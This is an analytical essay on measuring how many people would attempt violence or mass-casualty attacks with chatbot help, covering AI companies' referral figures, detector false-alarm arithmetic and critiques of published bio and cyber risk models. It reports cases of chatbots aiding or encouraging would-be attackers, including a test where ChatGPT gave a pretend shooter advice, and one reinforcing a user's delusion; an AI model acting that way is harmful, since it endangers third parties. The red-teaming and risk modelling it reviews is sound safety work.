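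Chatbot companies' records also avoid some faults of the earlier evidence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, knows how many people use its product, and users who discuss violence usually raise the subject themselves, without pressure from an informant. OpenAI can also read what they write. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read real ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to help improve the company's models.

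Most chatbot conversations are private, so outside researchers usually have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. They could study image requests to Grok only because those requests were public.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for violent users. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then read it in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

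The company could publish a count for each of these stages, but so far it has given a figure only for the last. On 30 October 2026 it announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give the number of users or conversations behind that figure, the countries involved, the number of arrests or the total for any earlier quarter.

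Most other published figures have no denominator either.

| Company | Figure | Period | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 200 referrals to law enforcement | July–September 2026 | None given |
| OpenAI | 794 government requests for user data, 28 of them emergencies | January–June 2026 | None given |
| OpenAI | 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC | January–June 2026 | None given |
| Anthropic | 11.4 million accounts banned, for all reasons | January–June 2026 | None given |
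| Anthropic | 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC | January–June 2026 | None given |
| OpenAI | 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning | One week, 2025 | 800 million weekly users |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week in February. Two hundred referrals a quarter is 800 a year, or roughly 0.9 a year per million weekly users. That is about eleven times the rate of serious orders at the fake hitman website, and a little under half the rate at which adults in Houston hired the undercover investigator Gary Johnson.

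But this is a rate of referrals, which depends on OpenAI's threshold for making them. The company loosened its criteria after a mass shooting in February 2026, so referrals would probably have risen even if its users had not changed. OpenAI also offered little evidence that the referrals prevent violence. One of the two cases it cited involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so police must have arrested him in June, before the quarter began. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

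The largest number in the table is the least informative about violence, because Anthropic (2026) counts every account it banned for breaking any of its rules, including rules about which countries it serves. One person can also open many accounts. Users appealed against 398,000 of the bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, or about one in ten. The error rate for all bans may be different, since some users may not have appealed, whether or not they deserved the ban. Neither Anthropic's transparency page nor OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has a figure for accounts banned over violence.

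Government emergency requests to OpenAI rose from 10 in the second half of 2025 to 28 in the next six months, and government requests for the content of conversations rose from 75 to 146. These requests can concern any crime, and their number also rises as more police officers learn that a suspect's chats may be useful evidence.

The companies also publish reports on misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes, among other cases, a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. Such reports are good evidence of how people misuse the models, but they cover only selected cases, so they don't show how common misuse is.

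The suicide figure is the only one in the table with a denominator. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI could presumably calculate a similar figure for plans to hurt others.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not listed the figures it will contain. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Some users will then stop before they have written anything that would justify a referral, so later referral counts may fall even if people's intentions don't change.

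### Asking, meaning it and needing the tool

Latent demand consists of people who intend an attack but would not act without a chatbot's help. Counting violent requests doesn't measure this group, because some requests come from people who don't intend an attack and others from people who would have attacked without a chatbot.

Conversations alone often don't reveal which of these a user is. Mother Jones describes a Texas teenager who spent hours asking ChatGPT to create scenarios in which he attacked his school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and as far as the company knows, he has not committed any violence since. He may have been fantasising, or he may have planned an attack and changed his mind.

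A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida seemed more determined. He told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He noted the places she often went and said he had bought several guns. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had never owned a gun. If so, he lied to ChatGPT about buying them, which makes it harder to know what else he exaggerated.

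An arrest also removes the best evidence of intent, which is what the person would have gone on to do. Cases that OpenAI flagged but did not report are more useful for research. If OpenAI checked what happened to everyone whose account it had banned for violence, it could estimate how many went on to attack. It has not published such a follow-up.

Even that would not show how many people needed the chatbot. To find out, a researcher would have to compare attack rates among similar people with and without chatbot access, or check whether attacks increased when chatbots became more helpful.

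### Attacks in which the attacker used a chatbot

Public records describe only a few AI-assisted attacks, and in most of them the attacker already had the weapon or could easily have got one.

In January 2025 a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He was the only person who died. He had asked ChatGPT about using explosives and avoiding surveillance. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him information already available on the internet and warnings against illegal activity. The company has an interest in saying so, but nothing public shows that he depended on the answers. They may have saved him some time.

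The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 comes closer to a case in which the attacker lacked knowledge. Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of killing two people and injuring six, had asked ChatGPT what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest. Less than three minutes before the first shot, when he already had the gun, he asked a basic question about operating it, and ChatGPT answered. He may not have known the answer, but a manual or an ordinary web search would have told him.

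Over nearly four months, a teenage boy in Finland sent ChatGPT hundreds of queries about stabbing, hiding evidence and past mass killings. Then, in May 2025, he stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school. A knife attack needs very little instruction, so the chatbot probably didn't give him an ability he lacked. It could have helped sustain his interest, though he might equally have read about killers elsewhere.

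AI is more likely to have supplied something a person lacked in cases involving explosives, because most people don't know how to make them. Investigators said that Guy Bartkus used an AI chat program to research explosives for his attack on a California fertility clinic in May 2025. A man arrested on Long Island the next month allegedly used AI to help build seven explosive devices. It remains unclear whether either man could have managed with a search engine.

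The Tumbler Ridge shooting has had the most influence on policy, although the public knows least about what the chatbot contributed. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold for doing so. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, before dying by suicide. OpenAI found the user's second account only after the attack.

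Victims' families allege in lawsuits that Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT to plan the shooting. As of April 2026, nobody had published the June 2025 conversations and it was unclear how she had used the second account, so the available evidence can't show whether the chatbot had any effect. Police and doctors had also known about her long before, and police had once taken guns from the home. A detector did pick out her account eight months before the shooting, but it is unknown how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

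In August 2025, a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. A lawsuit claims that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was trying to poison him. If the claim is true, the chatbot helped to create his motive, much as an FBI informant helped to create James Cromitie's. His mother's death would then be additional harm from AI, but a count of people who already wanted to kill would not have included him.

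Specialists who assess threats of violence think that encouragement matters a great deal. Several told Mother Jones that dangerous cases involving chatbots are increasing. One had seen about half a dozen recently, and said that getting technical information made insecure people feel powerful. These specialists are well informed, but they meet only people who have already alarmed somebody, so they would never see anyone who calmed down after talking to a chatbot.

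As more people use chatbots, more attackers will have chat logs, even if chatbots have no effect on violence. If a third of young men use ChatGPT and attackers are as likely to use it as other young men, about a third of attackers will have used it, just as nearly all of them have used a search engine. Showing that chatbots had increased violence would require a rise in attacks overall, or a faster rise among users than among similar people who don't use them.

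### Tests with pretend attackers

In April 2026 the journalist behind the Mother Jones investigation posed as someone preparing a mass shooting. He reported that ChatGPT resisted at first but then gave him extensive advice and encouragement. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found in 2026 that eight in ten leading chatbots typically assisted testers who posed as people planning attacks.

These tests measure how much help chatbots give with dangerous requests. Whether the chatbots agree or refuse, the results don't show how many real users want such help, because the testers decide how many requests to make. Laboratory trials of AI help have the same limit.

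People who pretend to be attackers can also distort the company's own data. Someone posing as a killer looks like a real one to an automated detector, and thousands of safety researchers, reporters and curious teenagers may be posing this way. The journalist asked OpenAI whether its system had flagged his account, but the company declined to answer.

### Who is counted by mistake, and who is missed

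Besides testers, the inflated counts include novelists who ask how a murderer would avoid the police, students who ask about past massacres, and angry people who say things they don't mean. The share of requests from people who intend no harm is probably even larger than the nine in ten at the joke website RentAHitman.com, where making a request took more effort because people had to fill in an order form.

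Other people are missing from the records. A careful attacker can avoid stating his purpose, and anyone with a suitable computer can download a model and run it without any company seeing the requests. OpenAI also rarely examines the conversations of its more than 9 million users on business plans. They are only about 1 per cent of its users, but most of the half-dozen recent cases described by the threat specialist involved possible violence at corporate workplaces.

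Even a conversation that reaches the company may not get adequate review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Publicity about referrals may also drive away some users who seriously intend harm, while those who are only curious have less reason to leave.

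The two biases don't cancel out, because harmless users inflate the count of people who ask, while concealment mostly removes people who intend harm. A company could report a million violent conversations and still miss most of the people planning an attack. Not all attackers conceal what they ask. The Finnish boy made hundreds of revealing queries, and Ikner asked about school shooters under an account that OpenAI could later link to him. But investigators find attackers who leave records more easily than those who don't, so these cases don't show that most attackers are careless.

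### How false alarms hide a rare signal

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, seriously plan an attack in a given year. A detector catches 90 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Human reviewers then pass on 90 per cent of the real cases it flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. These figures are assumptions, because OpenAI has not published its error rates.

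| | People planning an attack | Other people | Share who are planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 810 | About 10,000 | 1 in 13 |

The detector is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless users, yet more than 99.9 per cent of the people it flags are harmless. The general formula is

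Share of flags that are real = r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of users planning an attack, s is the share of them the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless users it flags. For half the flags to be real, f would have to be about 0.9 in a million, roughly a thousand times lower than in the example.

Human review helps a lot, but twelve of every thirteen people referred would still be harmless. If OpenAI's 800 referrals a year had the same accuracy, about 60 would concern someone planning an attack. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police do not always respond appropriately to the reports.

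The example also understates how often a detector would make errors, because it allows only one chance of error per person per year. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries would produce 2.5 million false alarms a day. At one minute each, checking them would take more than 5,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

False alarms also make it harder to measure latent demand, because they can hide a large change in the number of people planning attacks. Suppose that number rose tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. The detector would flag about 1,009,000 people instead of 1,000,900, an increase of less than 1 per cent. A slight change in the detector, or a popular new crime series, could easily move the total by more than that, even if the number of planners stayed the same.

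Suicidal planning is easier to measure than attack planning because it is much more common. If the detector behind OpenAI's figure wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of users each week, 400,000 of the 1.2 million people would be false alarms, but the other 800,000 would be real. If one in a million users were a would-be attacker, a detector with the same error rate would flag about 500,000 of a billion users wrongly and at most 1,000 correctly.

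## How do published AI risk models count would-be attackers?

No one has yet derived an attempt rate from chatbot records, so anyone who models AI misuse has to estimate or assume one. Righetti, Clymer and colleagues, and Murray and colleagues took three different approaches in their 2025 models.

### Six factors and three groups

Righetti's model covers lone actors and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with a virus they have made. It leaves out chemical weapons, anthrax, governments and larger organisations. It multiplies six factors:

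Expected deaths a year = people × success in the laboratory × success outside it × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Success outside the laboratory includes getting materials and avoiding the police. The attempt rate counts people who spend at least a month of a given year working towards such an attack. A release counts as an epidemic if it kills at least 10,000 people. In the model, the chance of that is 20 per cent and the likely death toll is 2.5 million.

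The first group is people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. The second is science graduates, meaning anyone with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the third is everyone else. All three include only people who could pay the $10,000 to $100,000 that the equipment might cost. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year, roughly a quarter of their biology doctorates. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to count the year groups that still have usable skills, by 0.6 to include only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives about 90,000 people in the first group, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after a comparison with private data.

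The main AI scenario assumes that, in a controlled trial, AI has enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to recreate a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It also assumes that AI has helped them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rated as satisfactory.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
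| Succeed in the laboratory | 20%, or 40% with AI | 1%, or 11% with AI | 0.1%, or 1% with AI |
| Succeed outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03, or 0.06 with AI | 0.01, or 0.02 with AI |

Righetti's summary mislabels the third row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which would make trained biologists the easiest to catch. The detailed estimates show that it is the share who get past the obstacles. AI helps with planning, but the people who newly succeed in the laboratory are probably less able than those who could manage without AI. Righetti assumes that these two effects roughly cancel, so the share stays the same in the AI scenario.

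The laboratory figures also depend on how long people keep trying. Drawing on past plots and a survey, Righetti estimates that of those who put in one month, about 32 per cent would last three months, 16 per cent six months and 8 per cent a year. The 11 per cent figure for science graduates therefore looks too high, because it is taken unadjusted from the imagined trial, in which researchers pay people to work for three months. Only about a third of real attackers would last that long, which would reduce the figure to less than 4 per cent, though those who carried on for longer would raise it somewhat.

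### Where the attempt rates come from

Righetti bases the attempt rates on four kinds of evidence and gives the calculations in an appendix. The first is past plots. START's database has 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins. If half of them had a science degree, and there were 21 million such graduates throughout, the rate is

(13 × 0.5) ÷ (21 million × 30 years) = about 0.01 per million a year

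Many of these people would not have wanted an epidemic, which makes the figure too high, while unrecorded plots make it too low. Righetti assumes the two errors roughly cancel. The researcher Rose Hadshar used a stricter test, counting only groups since 1970 that might have used an epidemic virus if they could. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, which gives a rate about a quarter as high.

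The second kind of evidence is other rare violence. Airline pilots have deliberately crashed their planes about 0.3 times per million pilots a year, and the United States has had about 0.015 public mass shootings per million adults a year. Righetti thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are probably at least ten times rarer than either. He considers plots to kill the US president the closest comparison, and the rate given for these in the main text is about 0.1 per million people a year.

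That last figure seems to be a slip. The appendix counts 32 plots since the Second World War in a population that averaged 175 million adults, or one plot per 400 million person-years (about 0.002 plots per million adults a year). The main text instead gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years.

For the third kind of evidence, Righetti used the sizes of online forums and the number of internet searches to estimate how many Americans hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity or a wish for the apocalypse. The estimate was about 330,000 people, of whom perhaps 27,000 hold an extreme version. Judging by jihadists, the far right and radical environmentalists, between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 extremists acts in a given year. Brian Jenkins's count of jihadist attackers, about one in 38,000 sympathisers a year, falls within that range. Righetti's resulting estimate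 is about one attempt every ten years in the United States, or 0.0005 per million people a year. Righetti treats this as a lower bound, since people can have motives other than ideology. Forum membership is a poor measure of belief, though, because many members are presumably joking or just curious.

The last kind is a survey of experts and forecasters, who gave much higher answers. Righetti found some of these answers unreasonable, suspected that people had misread the question, and used the survey only as an upper bound.

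The rate chosen for science graduates is 0.03 per million, roughly the geometric mean of the 0.01 from past plots and the 0.1 from assassination plots. The rate for biology PhDs is ten times as high, at 0.3 per million. Righetti argues that they are more likely to think of using a virus, and more likely to try because they have a better chance of succeeding. Righetti's example is Bruce Ivins, the army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

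The rate for science graduates looks high next to the evidence for it. It is twice the American rate of public mass shootings, even though those were assumed to be at least ten times more common. The appendix averages the evidence from incidents and beliefs to estimate that a given person has a one in a billion chance of making a serious attempt in a year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The main text uses 0.03 per million, or one in 33 million, which is 30 times the appendix's best guess and above its range.

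The best argument for the higher figure is that most attempts may never become public. An attempt here means only a month of work, and someone who gives up after six weeks of failed experiments would leave little trace. If people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed, the model's rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. START's records show about 0.4 a year, so the public record would be missing about five attempts in six. That is plausible, since specialists think the record misses an even larger share of ricin cases.

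### How much of the extra risk comes from new attempts

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could now carry out such an attack, and that 981,000 could do so with AI. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent (90 per cent interval 0.02 to 1.4) to 1.05 per cent (0.15 to 12.75). The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with low attempt rates.

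Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Both figures are probably below the true averages, because Righetti describes the 2,000 as the median of many simulations, and a few very deadly outcomes pull the average above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the usual skewed shape, the average is about four times the median.

Righetti doubles the attempt rates of the two larger groups in the AI scenario, explaining in a footnote that more people might be willing to try if they knew that AI had greatly improved their chances. The footnote gives no evidence for the size of this increase. The attempt rate for biology PhDs doesn't change, although their chance of success in the laboratory doubles too.

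These choices imply an elasticity of attempts with respect to cost for each group. For science graduates, success in the laboratory becomes 11 times as likely, so the cost per expected success falls to an eleventh, and attempts double. That gives an elasticity of ln 2 ÷ ln 11, or 0.29. The elasticity is 0.30 for the third group and zero for PhDs. The two nonzero values are at the bottom of the rough range of 0.3 to 0.7 for attacks bought from booter websites.

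We can find out how much the doubling matters by multiplying the best estimates in the table. For science graduates without AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic is

20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million × 20% = 0.03%

The same calculation for every group gives these results:

| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Without AI | With AI, same attempt rates | With AI, Righetti's attempt rates |
|---|---|---|---|
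| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| Science graduates | 0.03% | 0.34% | 0.69% |
| Others | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 0.68% | 1.13% |

The totals differ slightly from Righetti's because Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each factor at random from a range. If attempt rates stay at their present level, the risk still quadruples, but it rises by 0.52 percentage points instead of 0.97. Nearly half of the extra risk therefore comes from people who would not have tried without AI.

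New attempts matter this much only because the people making them would also have AI. If attempts doubled in the two larger groups but laboratory success stayed the same, the total would rise only from 0.16 to 0.20 per cent. Righetti found the same pattern in estimated deaths. Raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent gives fewer than 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their attempt rate to 1 per million gives fewer than 33,000, but doing both gives more than 100,000.

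The doubling also affects how the result compares with safety thresholds. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of $8.75 million per life, and notes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the number of attempts stayed the same, the increase would be about 6,500 deaths a year, or $57 billion. Thousands of deaths would still meet the definition, but their dollar value would be well below $100 billion.

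The initial attempt rates matter even more than the doubling. If both larger groups had the appendix's rate of one in a billion, and that rate doubled with AI, the risk would rise only from 0.12 to 0.28 per cent. If attempts instead rose in proportion to success in the laboratory (an elasticity of 1), the risk under Righetti's original rates would be more than 5 per cent a year.

In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find a deadlier virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1.3 per cent and expected deaths to 52,000. Righetti keeps the first scenario's attempt rates, although a deadlier virus might attract some people and put others off.

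### What the reviewers changed

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent (interval 0.1 to 3.3) with it. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These results are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft containing the author's estimates, so their estimates were not independent.

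The reviewers disagreed about whether AI would increase attempts. One expected attempts to rise in every group, most of all among science graduates. Another considered raising the attempt rates but decided that it was "too speculative", and two others made similar comments. Leaving the rates unchanged amounts to estimating that the elasticity is zero.

The reviewers also disagreed about which group is the most dangerous. Four suggested that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, for example because they have more to lose, and two argued the opposite. The disagreement matters a great deal for today's risk, because three-quarters of it comes from biology PhDs in the calculation above. If PhDs had the same attempt rate as science graduates, today's risk would fall from 0.16 to 0.05 per cent. The risk with AI would fall only from 1.13 to 0.92 per cent, because most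 of it comes from the two larger groups.

### A survey that did ask about demand

For an upper bound, Righetti used a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. The headline estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent with more capable AI. In the question closest to Righetti's main AI scenario, the estimate rose to about 2 per cent.

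A headline forecast of 1.5 per cent does not show whether the forecaster is imagining many incompetent attackers or a few capable ones. But the survey also asked directly what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon, with the aim of killing more than 10,000 people. From the answers, Righetti calculates roughly one in 100,000 for biology PhDs and one in ten million for people without that expertise, but calls the calculation "hacky". Two respondents' answers implied one in 1,000.

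These answers are hard to reconcile with the headline forecast. One in 100,000, or 10 per million, gives 1.5 attempts a year among 150,000 PhDs, and one in ten million adds two a year among 20 million science graduates. The survey's other answers imply that about 11 per cent of PhDs and 1 per cent of science graduates would succeed in the laboratory. With Righetti's figures for the remaining steps, the yearly risk without any help from AI comes to about 2.2 per cent, seven times the headline forecast. The headline forecast should, if anything, be higher than this figure, because it includes laboratory accidents.

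Part of the mismatch comes from combining typical answers from different people, and some respondents may give a release a lower chance of causing an epidemic than Righetti does. But many respondents probably didn't build their headline forecast from an attempt rate. Their forecasts are still informed judgements about the total risk, but we can't work out from them how many attackers these respondents expect.

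Better evidence about laboratory work would not fix this. For example, the trial in which mid-2025 AI models gave 153 novices no significant help is a reason to lower an estimate of how much those models could help a beginner. But it should not change an estimate of how many beginners would try, because the researchers recruited the participants and gave them the tasks.

### A safety case with a fixed number of attempts

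A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary AI company whose model, without safeguards, could help a beginner cause large-scale harm. The company wants to know whether its safeguards slow misuse enough to keep the risk below a set limit.

An attempt in this model means that a beginner with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The yearly risk is

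Risk = a × D × the average of p(t)

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, and p(t) is the chance that someone who works for t days will succeed. The average runs over the different lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend, which experts estimate.

Safeguards work by slowing attackers down. For example, someone using an unprotected model might make 100 useful requests in 50 days and then have a 10 per cent chance of success. If testers paid by the company need another 60 days to get 100 requests past its safeguards, the attacker would need 110 days to reach the same 10 per cent chance, and many attackers will have given up by then. The company compares the resulting risk with the risk if it had never released the model.

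The number a is the same in both cases. Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false but that a company can make up for this by choosing cautious values. That works fairly well in the earlier example of a tool that raised the chance of success from 1 to 10 per cent and tripled attempts. A company that set a at one would find only about a third of the 0.29 extra successes a year, but setting it at three would give 0.27. To choose three, the company would need to know how many people will try once the AI model is available, and the safety case offers only expert judgement as a source for that number.

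Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards, again assuming that publication doesn't change how often people attempt an attack. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a company that responds within one month is in time. But news of the method might well prompt more attempts, just as requests to Grok surged when Elon Musk showed what it could do. More attempts would shorten the three months, though probably not to a few days, because each attack still takes weeks of work.

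The model also assumes that AI affects the risk only through the time an attack takes. It therefore leaves out both deterrence and the possibility that a chatbot encourages someone to attack. The imaginary company checks users' identities, bans accounts and reports the worst cases to the police, but in the model a ban only makes the attack take longer. In reality some people would stop out of fear, which would make the safeguards work better than the model predicts.

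### Nine models of cybercrime

Murray and colleagues model scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. Each model first uses data from police, government agencies and security companies to estimate a baseline in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. Cyberattacks are common enough to count, which is a big advantage over modelling biological attacks. The models then estimate how AI would change the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, their chance of success and the damage.

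A model that separates the number of attackers from attempts per attacker can distinguish two kinds of growth in attempts. If 100 criminals who each make 20 attempts a year use AI to make 40, the total rises from 2,000 to 4,000. It rises by the same amount if another 100 people take up the crime and make 20 attempts each, but the police may know nothing about these new attackers.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated, for example, how many attackers there would be if AI could solve a particular test problem, then repeated the estimate for harder problems. This one scenario required 50 estimates per person, so the researchers used an AI model to simulate five different experts for the other eight. One human expert checked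 the model's answers for anything implausible.

The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by less than 6 per cent on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Nobody yet knows which group was closer to the truth. But if the human experts were right, the other eight models probably underestimate how many more attacks AI will cause.

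In seven of the nine scenarios, AI available in late 2025 increased the risk. All four factors contributed, but none was the main cause in every scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The choice of scenarios leaves out some latent demand. The modellers favoured attacks that are already common and dropped those they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking power or water systems. Hobbyists may be unable to do this today, but if some of them want to, such attacks could appear suddenly when AI makes them possible. The models allow for criminals who move up from attacking small companies to attacking large ones. But each scenario has its own model, so adding up the results could count such a criminal twice.

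Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can use everything an AI model can do, either because they have got around its safeguards or because they have modified a model they downloaded. Clymer and colleagues model safeguards in detail but hold the number of attempts fixed. Neither paper can therefore show how many people safeguards would deter.

### What counts as an attempt

The three models define an attempt differently, so a number from one can't go straight into another.

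| Model | What counts as an attempt | Does AI change the number? |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | At least a month of work towards an epidemic | Doubles, except among biology PhDs |
| Clymer and colleagues | More than two weeks of work by a beginner | No |
| Murray and colleagues | A cyberattack that gets past the preparation stage | Yes, by an amount that experts or an AI model estimate |

In some of the cyber models, attackers who fail to find a target or the necessary tools never make an attempt. If AI helps them prepare, the number of attempts rises even though no one has become more willing to attack. The increase therefore includes some people who were already trying, so it would overstate latent demand.

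The difference between two weeks and a month of effort also affects the count. Righetti estimates that about half of attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. If that also holds for short periods, about twice as many people would put in two weeks as would put in a month, and a company that took its number of attempts from Righetti's rates would have to double it before using it in the safety case.

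## How should the evidence be turned into an estimate?

An analyst has to decide what counts as an attempt before counting anything. The estimate can then follow six steps:

1. Name the harm and the group of people who might do it.
2. Choose a reference class of similar past cases.
3. Divide the number of cases by the number of people and the years they had to act.
4. Correct for cases that are missing and cases that don't belong.
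5. Apply a range of elasticities to allow for extra attempts as the harm gets easier.
6. Carry the uncertainty in each step through to the result.

Righetti modelled a lone actor's attempt to cause an epidemic. For the roughly 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, the closest reference class for that harm is biological attacks by trained biologists. This class has one well-known case from 2001 to 2025, the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right to blame Bruce Ivins.

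### One case, or none

Over 25 years, 150,000 people add up to 3.75 million person-years. One case in that time is a rate of 0.27 per million people a year, close to the 0.3 that Righetti chose for this group.

The true rate could be very different, because a rate that averages one case in 25 years will often produce none or two in that time. Statisticians use the Poisson distribution for counts of rare, independent events. For one observed case, McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives exact 95 per cent limits of 0.025 and 5.57 for the long-run average number of cases per 25-year period. Dividing these limits by 3.75 million person-years gives the second row of the table.

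| Cases in 3.75 million person-years | Rate per million a year | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.98 | – |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.007 to 1.5 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.06 to 1.9 | 30 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 3.5 | 6 |

The choice of years matters too. Someone posted the anthrax letters in 2001, so an analyst who counts from 2002 to 2026 finds no cases in the same length of time. That doesn't make the rate zero, but 3/n gives an upper limit for it, as it does for a sting that everyone refuses, with n now counted in person-years. If the rate is r, the chance of seeing no cases in n person-years is e^(−r × n), which falls to 5 per cent when r × n is about 3. The upper limit here is 0.8 per million a year. (The table has 0.98 because it allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end instead of 5 per cent at one end.) Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in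 *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who reported no complications.

The rule assumes that every attempt becomes public. If only a share d of attempts does, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (n × d). If five in six attempts never become public, as Righetti's rates imply, the limit for biologists is nearly 5 per million.

Across this interval, expected deaths a year from this group range from about 130 at a rate of 0.007 per million to about 29,000 at a rate of 1.5, using Righetti's figures for the other factors once AI can help. The upper end matters more than the lower because expected deaths depend on the average of the possible rates. If 0.007, 0.27 and 1.5 were equally likely, the average would be 0.59, more than twice the middle value.

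### From the count to a final range

The count of one needs two corrections. Some attempts never become public, so the true number might be up to ten times higher. According to the government, Ivins wanted to cause alarm rather than an epidemic, so perhaps as few as a tenth of attackers like him belong in the count. The middle values of the two corrections cancel out, but both corrections make the estimate more uncertain.

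The next step is to allow for AI, which in Righetti's scenario doubles a trained biologist's chance of success in the laboratory and so halves the cost per expected success. Attempts then rise by a factor of 2 to the power of the elasticity, so they stay the same at an elasticity of 0 and double at 1. The range of 0 to 1 is deliberately wider than the 0.3 to 0.7 estimated from booter attacks, because booter attacks are so different from biological ones.

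| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate from one case, per million a year | 0.007 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| Unrecorded attempts | × 1 | × 3.2 | × 10 |
| Share who would want an epidemic | × 0.1 | × 0.32 | × 1 |
| Extra attempts because of AI | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Combined rate, per million a year | 0.007 | 0.4 | 4 |

The steps are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so multiplying all the low values, which gives 0.0007, and all the high ones, which gives 30, would produce too wide a range. Analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws that Righetti used. The last row uses a rougher method that can be done by hand, which takes the logarithm of each step's possible error, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the square root. This gives a range of about 130 to 80,000 expected deaths a year, with about 7,000 in the middle, and doesn't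 include uncertainty about success rates or the deadliness of the virus.

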